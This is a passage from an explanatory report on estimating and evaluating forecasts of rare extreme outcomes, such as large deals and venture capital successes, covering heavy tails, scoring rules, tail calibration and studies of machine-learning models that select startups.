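| 16% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

These portfolios are synthetic. Sakamoto and colleagues took the average correlation of 0.12 from credit risk research and estimated the links between sectors, places and founder types from public share prices between 2020 and 2025. The direction of the effect follows from the mathematics, but its size in real venture portfolios could be quite different. Sakamoto and colleagues also warn that normally distributed shocks may understate how often extreme successes cluster.

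### How much the top 1% can hold

In the sales example, the firm knows every deal's value in advance. An investor doesn't know how much a successful company will return, and if the returns are heavy-tailed, the largest may dwarf all the others. The Pareto distribution is a simple model of this. All values exceed some minimum m, and the probability of a value above x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^a

The number a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. When a is above 1, the mean is finite and the largest fraction q of values holds a share of the total equal to

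q^(1 − 1/a)

For the top 1%, q is 0.01.

| Tail index | Share of the total held by the top 1% | Share of values below the mean | Data needed to halve the typical error of an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 70% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 22% | 81% | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 66% | 93% | About 2,000 times as much |

The last column shows how slowly the error in historical averages shrinks as data accumulates. With an index above 2, the typical error of an average of n values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. With an index between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/a), which is much slower when a is close to 1.

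Estimates of concentration have a similar problem. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated Pareto samples with an index of 1.1. In samples of 1,000 values, the top 1% held 41% of the total on average, compared with a true share of 66%. Even in samples of 100 million values, the average was only 61%. Samples usually lack the largest values, which add most to the top 1%'s share.

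A combined dataset looks at least as concentrated, on average, as the datasets it combines. A firm that pools records from several offices may therefore find its revenue more concentrated than any office had reported, even though its business hasn't changed. Estimating the tail index first and calculating the share from it avoids some of this bias, but small errors in the index can then cause large errors in the share.

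The power law for venture returns in the first section has a tail index of 1.05, one less than its exponent of 2.05. With no upper limit on returns, the top 1% of investments would produce 80% of the money returned. Leaving out returns above 1,000 times the investment reduces that share to about 40%, and leaving out those above 50 times reduces it to about 18%. An investor's estimate of how concentrated returns are therefore depends mostly on an upper limit that few investors have enough data to determine.

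### Why past averages are usually too low

The average of past returns is an unbiased estimate of the true mean, but when big winners are rare it is usually too low. Suppose that one in 200 investments of $1 million returns $300 million and the rest return $500,000 each, so the true mean is about $2 million. An investor with 100 past deals has a 61% chance of having had no big winner, in which case the average is $500,000 and the business looks unprofitable. There is a 30% chance of exactly one big winner, which raises the average to about $3.5 million, so no history of 100 deals gives an average near $2 million.

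A model fitted to a history without a big winner would forecast about $500,000 for every investment. Reweighting couldn't improve this, because the data contain no winner to weight more heavily. The error comes from too little data, so the investor can reduce it only with a longer record or evidence from other investors.

### The distribution of venture returns

The best-known evidence of that kind is the Correlation Ventures data from the first section, in which about two-thirds of financings lost money and 4% returned at least ten times the investment. Levine calculates that a $100 million fund with 20 companies and these average results would return about $206 million before fees, nearly $100 million of it from the expected 0.8 companies that return at least ten times the investment. An actual fund has a whole number of such companies, and if each investment had an independent 4% chance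 of being one, 44% of 20-company funds would have none. Levine calculates that a fund with none would fail to return its investors' capital after fees.

In the post on the later run of the data, Levine adds that more than half of the money invested went into companies that lost money. According to *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy*, this run covered more than 27,000 financings from 2009 to 2018. The first run covered 2004 to 2013. Because the two runs share half of their years, their similar results are only partly independent evidence.

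Correlation Ventures isn't a neutral source. An interview published by the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2014) describes it as a $165 million venture fund launched in 2010. It chooses its investments with a statistical model, so a finding that most financings lose money makes its approach look more valuable. Levine invested alongside it in at least one company. Correlation prepared the figures privately for itself and its partners, so outsiders can't easily check them.

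The first set of figures doesn't show how much the losing investments lost, but the portfolio paper cites a study of 1,808 investments made through AngelList, an online investing platform, in which those returning less than the original stake lost 81% on average. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) also finds heavily skewed results in a different dataset, where most startups had multiples near or below one and a few reached about ten. These multiples measure growth in the amount raised from one funding round to the next, with a zero for any startup that raised no further round within three years. They are a proxy and may differ a lot from the cash that investors eventually received.

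### Estimating the tail from the largest deals

Extreme value analysis is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of outcomes beyond any on record. Its peaks-over-threshold method uses only the values above a high threshold, so that thousands of ordinary deals don't determine the shape of the tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain the theory behind it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

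P(Y − u > x, given that Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and the shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail resembles a Pareto distribution with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and much lighter. If ξ is negative, values have an upper limit.

Suppose a firm has closed 2,000 deals, 40 of them above $1 million, and wants to know how often to expect one above $5 million. It chooses $1 million as the threshold and fits the distribution to the 40 excesses, which gives, say, σ = $0.5 million and ξ = 0.5. The fitted chance that a deal above $1 million exceeds $5 million is (1 + 0.5 × 4 / 0.5)^(−2), or 4%. Since 2% of all deals exceed $1 million, about one deal in 1,250 should exceed $5 million.

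This estimate is very uncertain. In large samples the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of values above the threshold, so here it is 0.24. A rough 95% range that also allows for the uncertainty in σ and in the 2% runs from one deal in 350 to one in 4,400. Belzile and Davison recommend at least about 20 values above the threshold and warn that the usual estimates can be badly biased in small samples.

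For venture returns with a tail index of 1.05, ξ would be about 0.95, and the fitted tail has a finite mean only if ξ is below 1. With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate of ξ would be about 0.2, so even that many large successes couldn't show whether the mean is finite. Real returns have a limit, but the method can't estimate it reliably from so few cases.

The threshold should be high enough that ordinary deals don't affect the estimate of the tail, but low enough to leave enough deals to fit. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing it. One check is whether the average excess changes in a straight line as the threshold rises, as it should if the distribution fits. In the example, deals above $1 million should exceed that threshold by $1 million on average, and deals above $2 million should exceed theirs by $2 million. With only a handful of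 deals above $2 million, however, the check will be weak.

Belzile and Davison illustrate the problem with 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. Their standard estimates of ξ varied with the threshold, but their estimates of a once-in-a-century rainfall hardly changed. An alternative method that assumes a Pareto-like tail gave higher and higher estimates as they included more of the smaller totals. A firm can likewise repeat its calculation at several thresholds. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that relying on a single threshold misstates the uncertainty, and develops a way to account for the choice of threshold in the final range.

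The basic method also assumes that conditions stay the same. If a firm has doubled its prices or begun selling to governments, its older large deals may be a poor guide to the next one. Large deals that close around the same time because of a shared cause provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Even a good fit estimates only how often very large deals occur. That can help the firm decide how much cash to hold in reserve, but it won't improve the forecast for any particular open deal.

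### What sales studies show about deal size

The evidence from real sales pipelines is limited. Yan and colleagues, Rezazadeh, and a team at IBM all tested models on real deals, but none reported error separately for small and large deals.

Rezazadeh comes closest, by measuring accuracy both by number of deals and by contract value. The accuracy figures from the firm's three months of using the model imply that the average deal the model got wrong was worth about 1.6 times as much as the average deal it got right. For the salespeople, the deals they got wrong were worth only about half as much as the ones they got right. More detailed figures from the same three months show a similar difference:

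| | Model, by number | Model, by value | Salespeople, by number | Salespeople, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted wins that the firm won | 85% | 71% | 82% | 79% |
| Share of actual wins predicted | 92% | 82% | 59% | 72% |

The model's results by value may be weaker because Rezazadeh generally set lower thresholds for larger contracts, so the model needed less evidence to predict a win. The salespeople may also have known more about their biggest clients. But in the earlier random sample, only 57% of the contract value that the salespeople predicted they would win was won, compared with 87% for the model. These results conflict, so they don't show whether the model or the salespeople judged large deals better.

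Yan and colleagues compared their model with salespeople's ratings at a large technology company, measuring how well each ranked winning deals above the others. In the first quarter of 2014, the model had the higher average score in six of eight regions, and the salespeople did better in North America and in Central and Eastern Europe. The measure counts every win equally, and the model uses deal size only as an input, so a model could score well while ranking the largest deals badly.

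The IBM team's results have the same gap. *Predicting Loss Risks for B2B Tendering Processes* (Zahid, Ong and colleagues, 2021) predicts whether a large IT provider will win a contract, decline to bid, lose to a competitor or see the client abandon the project. It reports average AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 across two business units and four regions. The data contain a separate record for each week a deal stayed open, so a deal that took a year to close can appear about 50 times. If large contracts take longer to negotiate, they may influence the results more than small ones, but because of the negotiation time rather than the contract value.

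## How to measure accuracy on rare outcomes

Suppose a firm has 10,000 finished deals, of which 100 ended in an extreme outcome such as a very large loss. A model that never predicts an extreme outcome is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses all 100 of the deals that matter most.

### Precision, recall and lift

A second model flags 200 of the deals as likely to end in an extreme outcome, and 40 of them do.

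| | Extreme outcome | Other outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Not flagged** | 60 | 9,740 | 9,800 |

This model is right about 9,780 deals, so its accuracy is only 97.8%. Three other measures show why it is more useful than the first:

- Precision is the share of flagged deals that end in an extreme outcome, here 40 of 200, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of extreme outcomes that the model flagged, here 40 of 100, or 40%.
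- Lift is precision divided by the base rate. The base rate is 1%, so the lift is 20, meaning that flagged deals are 20 times as likely to end in an extreme outcome as deals in general.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Flagging every deal gives a recall of 100%, but a precision of 1% and a lift of 1. Precision also depends on the base rate. If extreme outcomes were ten times rarer, and the model still flagged 40% of them and the same share of other deals as before, its precision would drop to 2.4%. Startup test sets can contain a larger share of successes than the market does, so precision measured on them can be higher than it would be in the market.

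A precision of 20% isn't necessarily a fault. If each of the 200 flagged deals had a 20% chance of an extreme outcome given everything on record, the firm should have expected 40 extreme outcomes among them. The 60 misses may not be a fault either. If the scores of the 9,800 unflagged deals add up to about 60, the firm should have expected about that many misses, though a model that made better use of the same features might have missed fewer.

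### The forecaster's dilemma

Recall covers only the deals that ended in an extreme outcome, so a model can maximise it by flagging every deal. Other measures restricted to those deals also reward overprediction. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 10,000 deals a 1% chance of an extreme outcome, which is correct, and another gives each a 90% chance. On the 100 extreme deals, the mean squared error is 0.98 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second. On all the deals, it is 0.01 for the first and 0.80 for the second.

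If people check forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this problem the *Forecaster's Dilemma*, which is also the title of their paper. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best possible forecasts explained a third of the variance. An "extremist" forecaster had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

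| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |
| Forecasts 0 every time | 0.99 | 4.30 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1. The best possible forecasts for them average only 0.7 because of regression toward the mean, while the extremist's forecasts average 3.2, which happens to be slightly closer. When the available information explained most of the variance, the best possible forecaster was also the most accurate on the extreme cases. The dilemma therefore arises when outcomes are hard to predict, as deal outcomes usually are.

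Lerch and colleagues found similar reversals in forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Across all quarters, the best of four models had parameters and volatility that could change over time. On the lowest-growth quarters, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model with constant volatility did better. For inflation, testing only on the highest readings made all four models look better at forecasting four quarters ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is implausible. The paper also cites a study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists in a Wall Street Journal survey tended to do worse overall if they did better on extreme cases.

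The balanced error described earlier has the same problem because it also sorts cases by outcome. Sorting them by forecast fixes this too. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends this for supermarket sales. Items that sell nothing on a given day all have forecasts above zero, so even perfect forecasts look too high for them.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, so lower scores are better. It is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by stating something other than what they believe. If outcomes follow the distribution G, then for any other forecast F

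E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)]

The Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, is proper because its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the event's true probability.

Giving extreme outcomes more weight makes the score improper, meaning that the true probability no longer scores best on average. If errors on extreme outcomes count 99 times as much as other errors, the forecast that scores best for an event with a 1% chance is 50%. Rebalancing the training data causes the same distortion. If the score counts only extreme outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is always 100%.

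Proper scores can differ greatly in how much they penalise errors about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, forecasting 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% but the expected logarithmic score by 25%. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so it is infinite when an event occurs after a forecast of zero. A firm that compares models only by Brier score could easily overlook a tenfold error in a small probability.

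For amounts of money, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for whether the outcome is at most z, added up over all z. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

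Suppose an investment has a 90% chance of returning nothing and a 10% chance of returning $10 million. A forecast with those probabilities has a CRPS of $0.1 million if the investment returns nothing and $8.1 million if it pays off, or $0.9 million on average. A forecast that it will certainly return nothing has a CRPS of zero if it returns nothing and $10 million if it pays off, or $1 million on average. The forecast with the correct probabilities has the lower, and therefore better, average score, even though the other forecast is exactly right nine times out of ten.

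The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

If w(z) is 1 above $5 million and 0 below it, the score ignores how well a forecast distinguishes between smaller amounts. The weight depends on z and not on the outcome, so the score remains proper. The score still includes every deal, so a forecast that gives a worthless investment a high chance of $10 million gets a large penalty. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ordinary CRPS on the highest 5% of outcomes favoured the extremist, by 0.79 to 0.96. The threshold-weighted CRPS on all outcomes favoured the best possible forecaster, by 0.018 to 0.575.

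Weighted scores can favour the wrong forecast when data are scarce. If no deal in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave the least probability to exceeding it gets the best score. A firm with 100 deals has a 37% chance of seeing none above a level that 1% of deals exceed. In that case, a forecast that such deals are impossible would beat the correct one. In simulations with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, raising the threshold made tests based on weighted scores more likely to favour a forecast whose tail was too light. Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores are generally little better than unweighted ones at identifying the better of two forecasts.

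### What scores cannot reveal about tails

Even unlimited data would not remove every difficulty. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast can have the wrong kind of tail and still have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. The result holds for any proper scoring rule under three conditions:

- The expected scores are finite.
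- Any mixture of two permitted forecasts is also a permitted forecast.
- At least one permitted forecast has a heavier tail than the true distribution.

The proof mixes a small share λ of the heavier-tailed forecast into the true distribution. As λ approaches zero, the mixture's expected score approaches the best possible score. But however small λ is, the heavier tail still dominates the mixture at extreme enough outcomes.

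For example, suppose deals are worth between zero and $1 million, with all values equally likely. A forecaster who knows this has an expected CRPS of about $167,000. A second forecaster uses the same distribution but adds a 0.1% chance of a $100 million deal. This raises the expected CRPS by only about $99, or 0.06%, but the second forecaster's predicted average deal value is 20% too high and the largest predicted deal is 100 times too big.

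The theorem applies to the tail index and the upper limit of a distribution, among other properties. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no scoring function can reliably identify the best forecast when forecasters state only the tail index or the upper limit. A firm can more easily score forecasts of less extreme properties, such as the 99% quantile, or that quantile together with the average loss beyond it. Many forecasts with wrong tails still have clearly worse scores, but a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee that the tail is right. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation for pretrained tabular models.

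### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the tail directly. The usual check of a forecast distribution calculates, for each case, F(y), the probability the forecast gave to an outcome no higher than the actual one. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so, for example, 10% of outcomes fall below their forecast's 10% quantile. Like the slope test for stretched forecasts, this check mostly reflects ordinary outcomes, so it can miss a faulty tail.

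Tail calibration has two parts, both of which use a high threshold t. The first concerns how often outcomes exceed it:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

The number of deals that exceed the threshold, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, should be close to 1. If the probabilities for 10,000 deals add up to 100 but 150 deals exceed the threshold, the ratio is 1.5, which means the forecasts underestimated how often large outcomes occur.

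The second part concerns how far outcomes exceed the threshold. For each case above t, one calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

and these values should also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecast gave a deal a 4% chance of exceeding $1 million and a 1% chance of exceeding $2 million, and the deal ended at exactly $2 million. With a threshold of $1 million, z is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. If most of the values are close to 1, the forecast tails are too light.

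The formal definition requires both conditions to hold in the limit as the threshold t approaches the highest possible outcome. In practice, people check a few high thresholds. The second condition uses only cases with outcomes above the threshold, but it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it compares those outcomes with what the forecast implied for such cases. It must be used with the first condition because it ignores how likely the forecast made such cases.

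Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A forecaster whose forecasts are too high as often as too low can pass the ordinary check because the errors cancel out, but they may not cancel out in the tail. A forecaster who is right about everything above $1 million and wrong about everything below it is calibrated only in the tail. Forecasts with either kind of calibration can still be uninformative.

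Allen and colleagues tested 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow from 2017 and 2018 at 112 weather stations in central Europe. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, and about one case in 200 exceeded the highest. Each raw forecast was a set of 51 physics-based simulations. These forecasts were badly calibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. They also compared two statistical corrections, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows for a heavier tail.

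Both corrections greatly improved ordinary calibration. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so a forecaster choosing by that score would have picked it. But its tails were much too light, and it failed both parts of the tail check at 10 and 15 millimetres. The other version assumed a different distribution, which mostly fixed the light tails. Tests still found evidence against its forecasts of how far rainfall would exceed 5 and 10 millimetres, and weak evidence against its forecasts of how often rainfall would exceed 15 millimetres. The tests may have overstated the evidence against all the methods, because they assumed independent cases, whereas one storm can affect many stations.

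### Training for tail calibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to fix such faults during training. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, using a linear model, a neural network that outputs a distribution, and a generative network that outputs samples. They first trained each model to minimise the CRPS, then added either a penalty for poor tail calibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS to the loss function. About 2.5% of wind speeds in the training data exceeded the threshold of 12.5 metres per second.

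The table shows how each addition changed the results on later data. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Addition to the loss | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.77% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.09% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.12% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.11% |
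| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +0.98% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.15% |

The linear model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but from a low level, and in absolute terms its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Still, the weighted CRPS looks like the better choice here, because it roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three models while barely worsening the CRPS.

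Better tail calibration did little to improve forecasts of strong winds. The threshold-weighted CRPS improved by at most 0.43% when the researchers trained the models on it, and worsened by 0.7% to 2% with the tail penalty. The models estimated more accurately how often strong winds occur and how strong they get, but hardly improved at predicting which days would have them, which would require more information.

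Wessel and colleagues also trained each of the two networks 100 times with different random starting points. The 100 versions of each network had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. For the first network, it ranged from reasonably good to far off. A firm that trains a model once and checks only its average score could therefore get good or bad tail calibration by chance. Both additions to the loss function made tail calibration much more consistent across versions.

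### How many deals a check needs

The wind and rain studies had tens of thousands of forecasts or long records from many stations. To see what a firm can learn from fewer deals, suppose that a model gives each deal a probability p₀ of an extreme outcome, but the true probability is p₁. A conventional test has a 5% risk of rejecting a correct forecast and an 80% chance of detecting the error. If the deals are independent, the number it needs is about

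n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Forecast probability | True probability | Deals needed | Extreme outcomes expected if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 86 | 9 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3,500 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 | 10 |

To detect that extreme outcomes happen twice as often as forecast, a firm needs enough deals to expect about ten such outcomes, however rare they are. Detecting smaller errors takes many more deals. The firm also needs more deals if outcomes share causes. For example, if it closes 100 deals a quarter and outcomes within a quarter have a correlation of just 0.01, it needs about twice as many deals as it would if outcomes were independent.

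### What a few hundred deals can show

A firm with 300 deals can check its model's forecasts of common events. If deals scored at 30% close 40% of the time, the firm needs about 170 of them to detect the error. It can also check a moderately high threshold, such as the value the model predicts each deal has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the true chance were 20%, the firm would almost certainly detect the error with 300 deals.

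Checking how far outcomes exceed that threshold is harder because only about 30 deals would be above it. With so few deals, a standard test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) would detect a problem only if the share of z values below some level differed from the expected share by more than about 24 percentage points. The test would probably miss a tail that is moderately too light, though it might detect one that is far too light.

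If the forecast probability of an extreme outcome is 1%, the firm should expect three in 300 deals. A two-sided 5% test would reject the forecast only if at least eight occurred, which would happen only about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 2%. Seeing none wouldn't be enough, because a 1% rate produces no extreme outcomes in 300 deals about 5% of the time. Recall would also be nearly meaningless, because with three extreme outcomes it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A model that flags 40% of such outcomes in the long run would miss all three about 22% of the time.

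The firm can estimate the chance of still rarer outcomes only by extrapolating from its larger deals with a peaks-over-threshold model or by using other firms' records. It can't check the estimate against its own data in a reasonable time. At 300 deals a year, it would need more than three years to collect 980 deals and 33 years to collect 9,900, and by then the oldest deals would be poor evidence about the current model.

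## What venture capital data show

Venture capital databases pool the records of thousands of investors, so they contain more examples of rare outcomes. Researchers have used them to test whether models can identify the few startups whose returns make up for all the others, and the results seem to conflict. One study finds that investors who adopt data tools back fewer major successes, while others find that models choose better companies than investors do. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies define success.

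### What investors did with data tools

Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, studied how venture capital firms' choices changed after they adopted machine learning and similar tools. Dozens of firms had built platforms that track startups and score them automatically, according to *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, an HEC Paris interview with Bonelli. Bonelli inferred which firms had adopted such tools from job postings, which are an imperfect signal because a firm that advertises for a data scientist may want one for some other task.

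Bonelli also measured how familiar each startup was by comparing its business description with those of earlier venture-funded startups in the same industry. A startup that scores low on this measure, called backward-similarity, is an unusual deal. But the measure depends on wording, so two companies that both describe themselves as online marketplaces could look similar even if they make money in different ways.

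After adopting the tools, firms shifted their investments toward startups with high backward-similarity. Within that group, they became better at choosing startups that survived and raised more money. But they became less likely to back startups that went public or obtained highly cited patents. Bonelli's 2025 revision of the paper reports the same pattern.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the firms earned less. If 60 of 100 equal investments return nothing, 36 return 1.5 times the money and four return 30 times, together they return 174 times the amount of one investment. If a model cuts the failures to 50 but also cuts the major successes to three, the total falls 8%, to 160.5. The 11 extra modest successes return 16.5 times the amount of one investment, so the total rises only if the lost major success would have returned less than that.

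Adopters may also have differed from other firms to begin with. A cautious firm might like both data tools and familiar businesses, without one causing the other. To separate the effect of the tools from such existing differences, Bonelli used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service in 2006. New software companies could now rent computing power instead of buying servers, so more people founded startups in certain industries. Investors who specialised in those industries had more startups to screen, which gave them a stronger reason to automate.

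This method assumes that cloud computing affected those investors' choices only by encouraging automation. This may not be true, because cheap computing also made it less expensive to try out a business idea, and venture investors changed their approach in response. If the most affected investors began making many small investments in untested startups, their share of major successes could have fallen even if they used no algorithms. The evidence that automation caused the pattern is therefore weaker than the evidence that the pattern exists.

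Bonelli's explanation is that past data are informative about companies that resemble earlier ones, but say little about breakthroughs. A well-calibrated model would then give most unfamiliar startups a score close to the base rate. If 7% of startups succeed, familiar ones might get scores from 2% to 20% and unfamiliar ones from 5% to 9%. An investor who funds only startups above 12% would never fund an unfamiliar one, even though the scores are well calibrated. More data on past startups may not make those scores more informative. But the investor could also consider how much each startup could return, rather than ranking them all by chance of success alone.

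The missed successes could come from the scores or from the way investors used them, since the tools rarely make the decision alone. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who were introducing AI in venture capital firms and found that the tools speed up the search for deals and the checks before an investment, but that humans still make the final decision.

In *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, Mazet Sonilhac asks whether founders might respond by starting more companies like those investors have already funded. If they did, later models would have even fewer unfamiliar startups to learn from.

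### Models that chose different companies

Venture databases often leave out companies that no investor backed, so they can't show what investors missed. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) instead uses French government records on 121,936 new companies, which include later revenue whether or not a company had raised venture capital. A survey of the founders supplied over 100 features, such as their education, their reasons for starting the company and the number of employees.

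Lyonnet and Stern trained a gradient boosting model on 84,583 companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, and tested it on 37,353 founded in 2010. Venture capitalists had backed 120 of the 2010 companies. Lyonnet and Stern compared those 120 with the 120 for which the model forecast the highest revenue at age five.

| | Venture-backed companies | Model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Still operating at age five | 69% | 91% |
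| Average revenue at age five | €283,000 | €1.34 million |
| In the top 5% by revenue | 15% | 60% |
| Number sold or taken public | 10 | 4 |
| Founders motivated by a new idea | 39% | 5% |
| High-tech companies | 13% | 1% |
| Average number of employees at the start | 2.3 | 6.7 |

The model was much better at finding companies with high revenue, but the investors chose more companies that had an exit, meaning that another firm bought them or they went public. Only 118 of the companies from 2010 had an exit, so 120 chosen at random would include about 0.4 exits on average. Training the model to predict the top 5% by revenue gave similar results, with 57% of its choices in the top 5% and three exits. Training it on exits raised the number of exits to 10, the same as the investors', but reduced the share in the top 5% to 32%.

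Lyonnet and Stern argue that exits are a poor target because investors help arrange them. A model trained on exits would learn to imitate past investors and overlook other kinds of good companies. The objection is reasonable, but investors need a way to turn a company's success into cash, and high revenue alone doesn't provide one.

The return estimates multiply each company's revenue by the typical ratio of sale price to revenue in its industry and assume typical deal terms. The venture-backed companies returned an estimated 0.7 times the money invested. Dropping the half with the lowest forecasts would have raised this to 0.98, and investing in the model's top 1% of all companies would have returned 2.05. Missing good companies therefore cost much more than backing bad ones. When the model was limited to the industries and locations of the investors' own companies, its advantage fell to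 about 50%. But the ratios came from American companies that had been sold or gone public, and most of the model's choices had done neither.

Nanda (2025), in *Discussion of “Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices”*, raises another problem. The main model predicts the logarithm of revenue, but investors look for companies that are outliers in actual euros. For example, a company with a 10% chance of earning €50 million and a 90% chance of failing has five times the expected revenue of one certain to earn €1 million. But Lyonnet and Stern measure revenue in thousands of euros, take the natural logarithm and give failed companies a zero. On that scale, the risky company's expected value is 1.1, compared with 6.9 for the safe one and an average of 2.4 for all new companies. An investor who chose the risky company would therefore appear to have made a predictable mistake.

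Training a model to predict which new companies will reach the top 5% by revenue avoids logarithms, but it counts a company that just reaches that level as much as one with 100 times the revenue. Nanda also reports finding it much harder to train models when promising startups usually either fail or become huge successes.

Investors may also have been unable to back the model's choices. Jang and Kaplan (2025) object in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* that the French data don't show which companies investors had considered. Nanda also questions why companies would have wanted venture capital if so many did well without it. To address such objections, Lyonnet and Stern restricted the model to companies whose founders had named raising money as a major difficulty. The gap narrowed considerably but didn't disappear.

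The forecasts were also related to later revenue among the venture-backed companies alone. This is better evidence that investors overlooked useful information, because investors had considered and chosen all of those companies. However, the finding still concerns revenue rather than returns.

One reason may be that investors give too much weight to signals that are only slightly informative. In the training data, graduates of elite schools founded 3.9% of the companies in the top 1% by revenue and 1.8% of the rest. A company with such a founder therefore had about a 2.2% chance of reaching the top 1%, compared with 1% for all companies. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that elite graduates were about three times as likely to get funding as their forecasts justified.

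Davenport's *Predictably Bad Investments* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about investors in the United States. It applies machine learning to data on about 16,000 startups and classifies about half of the investments as predictably bad, meaning their predicted returns were lower than investors could have expected elsewhere.

Jang and Kaplan object that PitchBook, the commercial database Davenport used, gives current information about companies, not what investors knew when they invested. For example, a startup that did well might later hire an experienced finance director. If the database lists that person on the team, a model could learn that startups with experienced finance directors succeed, even though the success came first. This would make investors' mistakes look more predictable than they were. Checking the claim properly would require copies of the database from the dates of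 the investments.

### Three investors with AI expertise

Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, disputes the idea that models avoid failures only by giving up major successes. The main sample is 34,902 American financing rounds from the database Crunchbase, about 7% of which involved a startup that later went public. For early rounds, a random forest was nearly four times as precise as random selection at identifying these startups. Across all rounds, it put 55% more money than random selection into startups that later went public, and about half as much into failures.

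The "average investor" in this comparison picks at random from startups raising money, so the model might not have beaten real investors. Still, the results show that a model trained to predict which startups go public can learn something about major successes. Bissoto also used a rough substitute for high returns, based on how much more money a startup later raised, and the models again did better than random selection.

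Bissoto then looked at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which released free machine learning software in 2015 and 2016. Before 2016, at least one of the three took part in 1.2% of the financing rounds of startups that later went public, compared with about 6.25% afterwards. Bissoto takes this as evidence that the companies used their expertise to find major successes.

The increase has other possible explanations. If the three companies made five times as many investments after 2016, their share of these rounds would rise about as much even if their judgement hadn't improved. Successful startups may also have become more eager to have them as investors. A better test would compare the share of each company's own investments that went public before and after 2016, and check whether the people who chose those investments had used a model.

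Bissoto and Bonelli agree on one point, since the three companies Bissoto studied also tended to avoid new sectors. Bissoto concludes that investors miss breakthroughs more because of how they use these tools than because of what the tools can do. If so, part of the weakness is fixable, for instance by training the models to predict going public instead of survival. Bissoto also found that the models' advantage stopped growing or declined slightly around 2015, as one would expect if more investors were using the same information.

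### One investor's judgement of 8,815 deals

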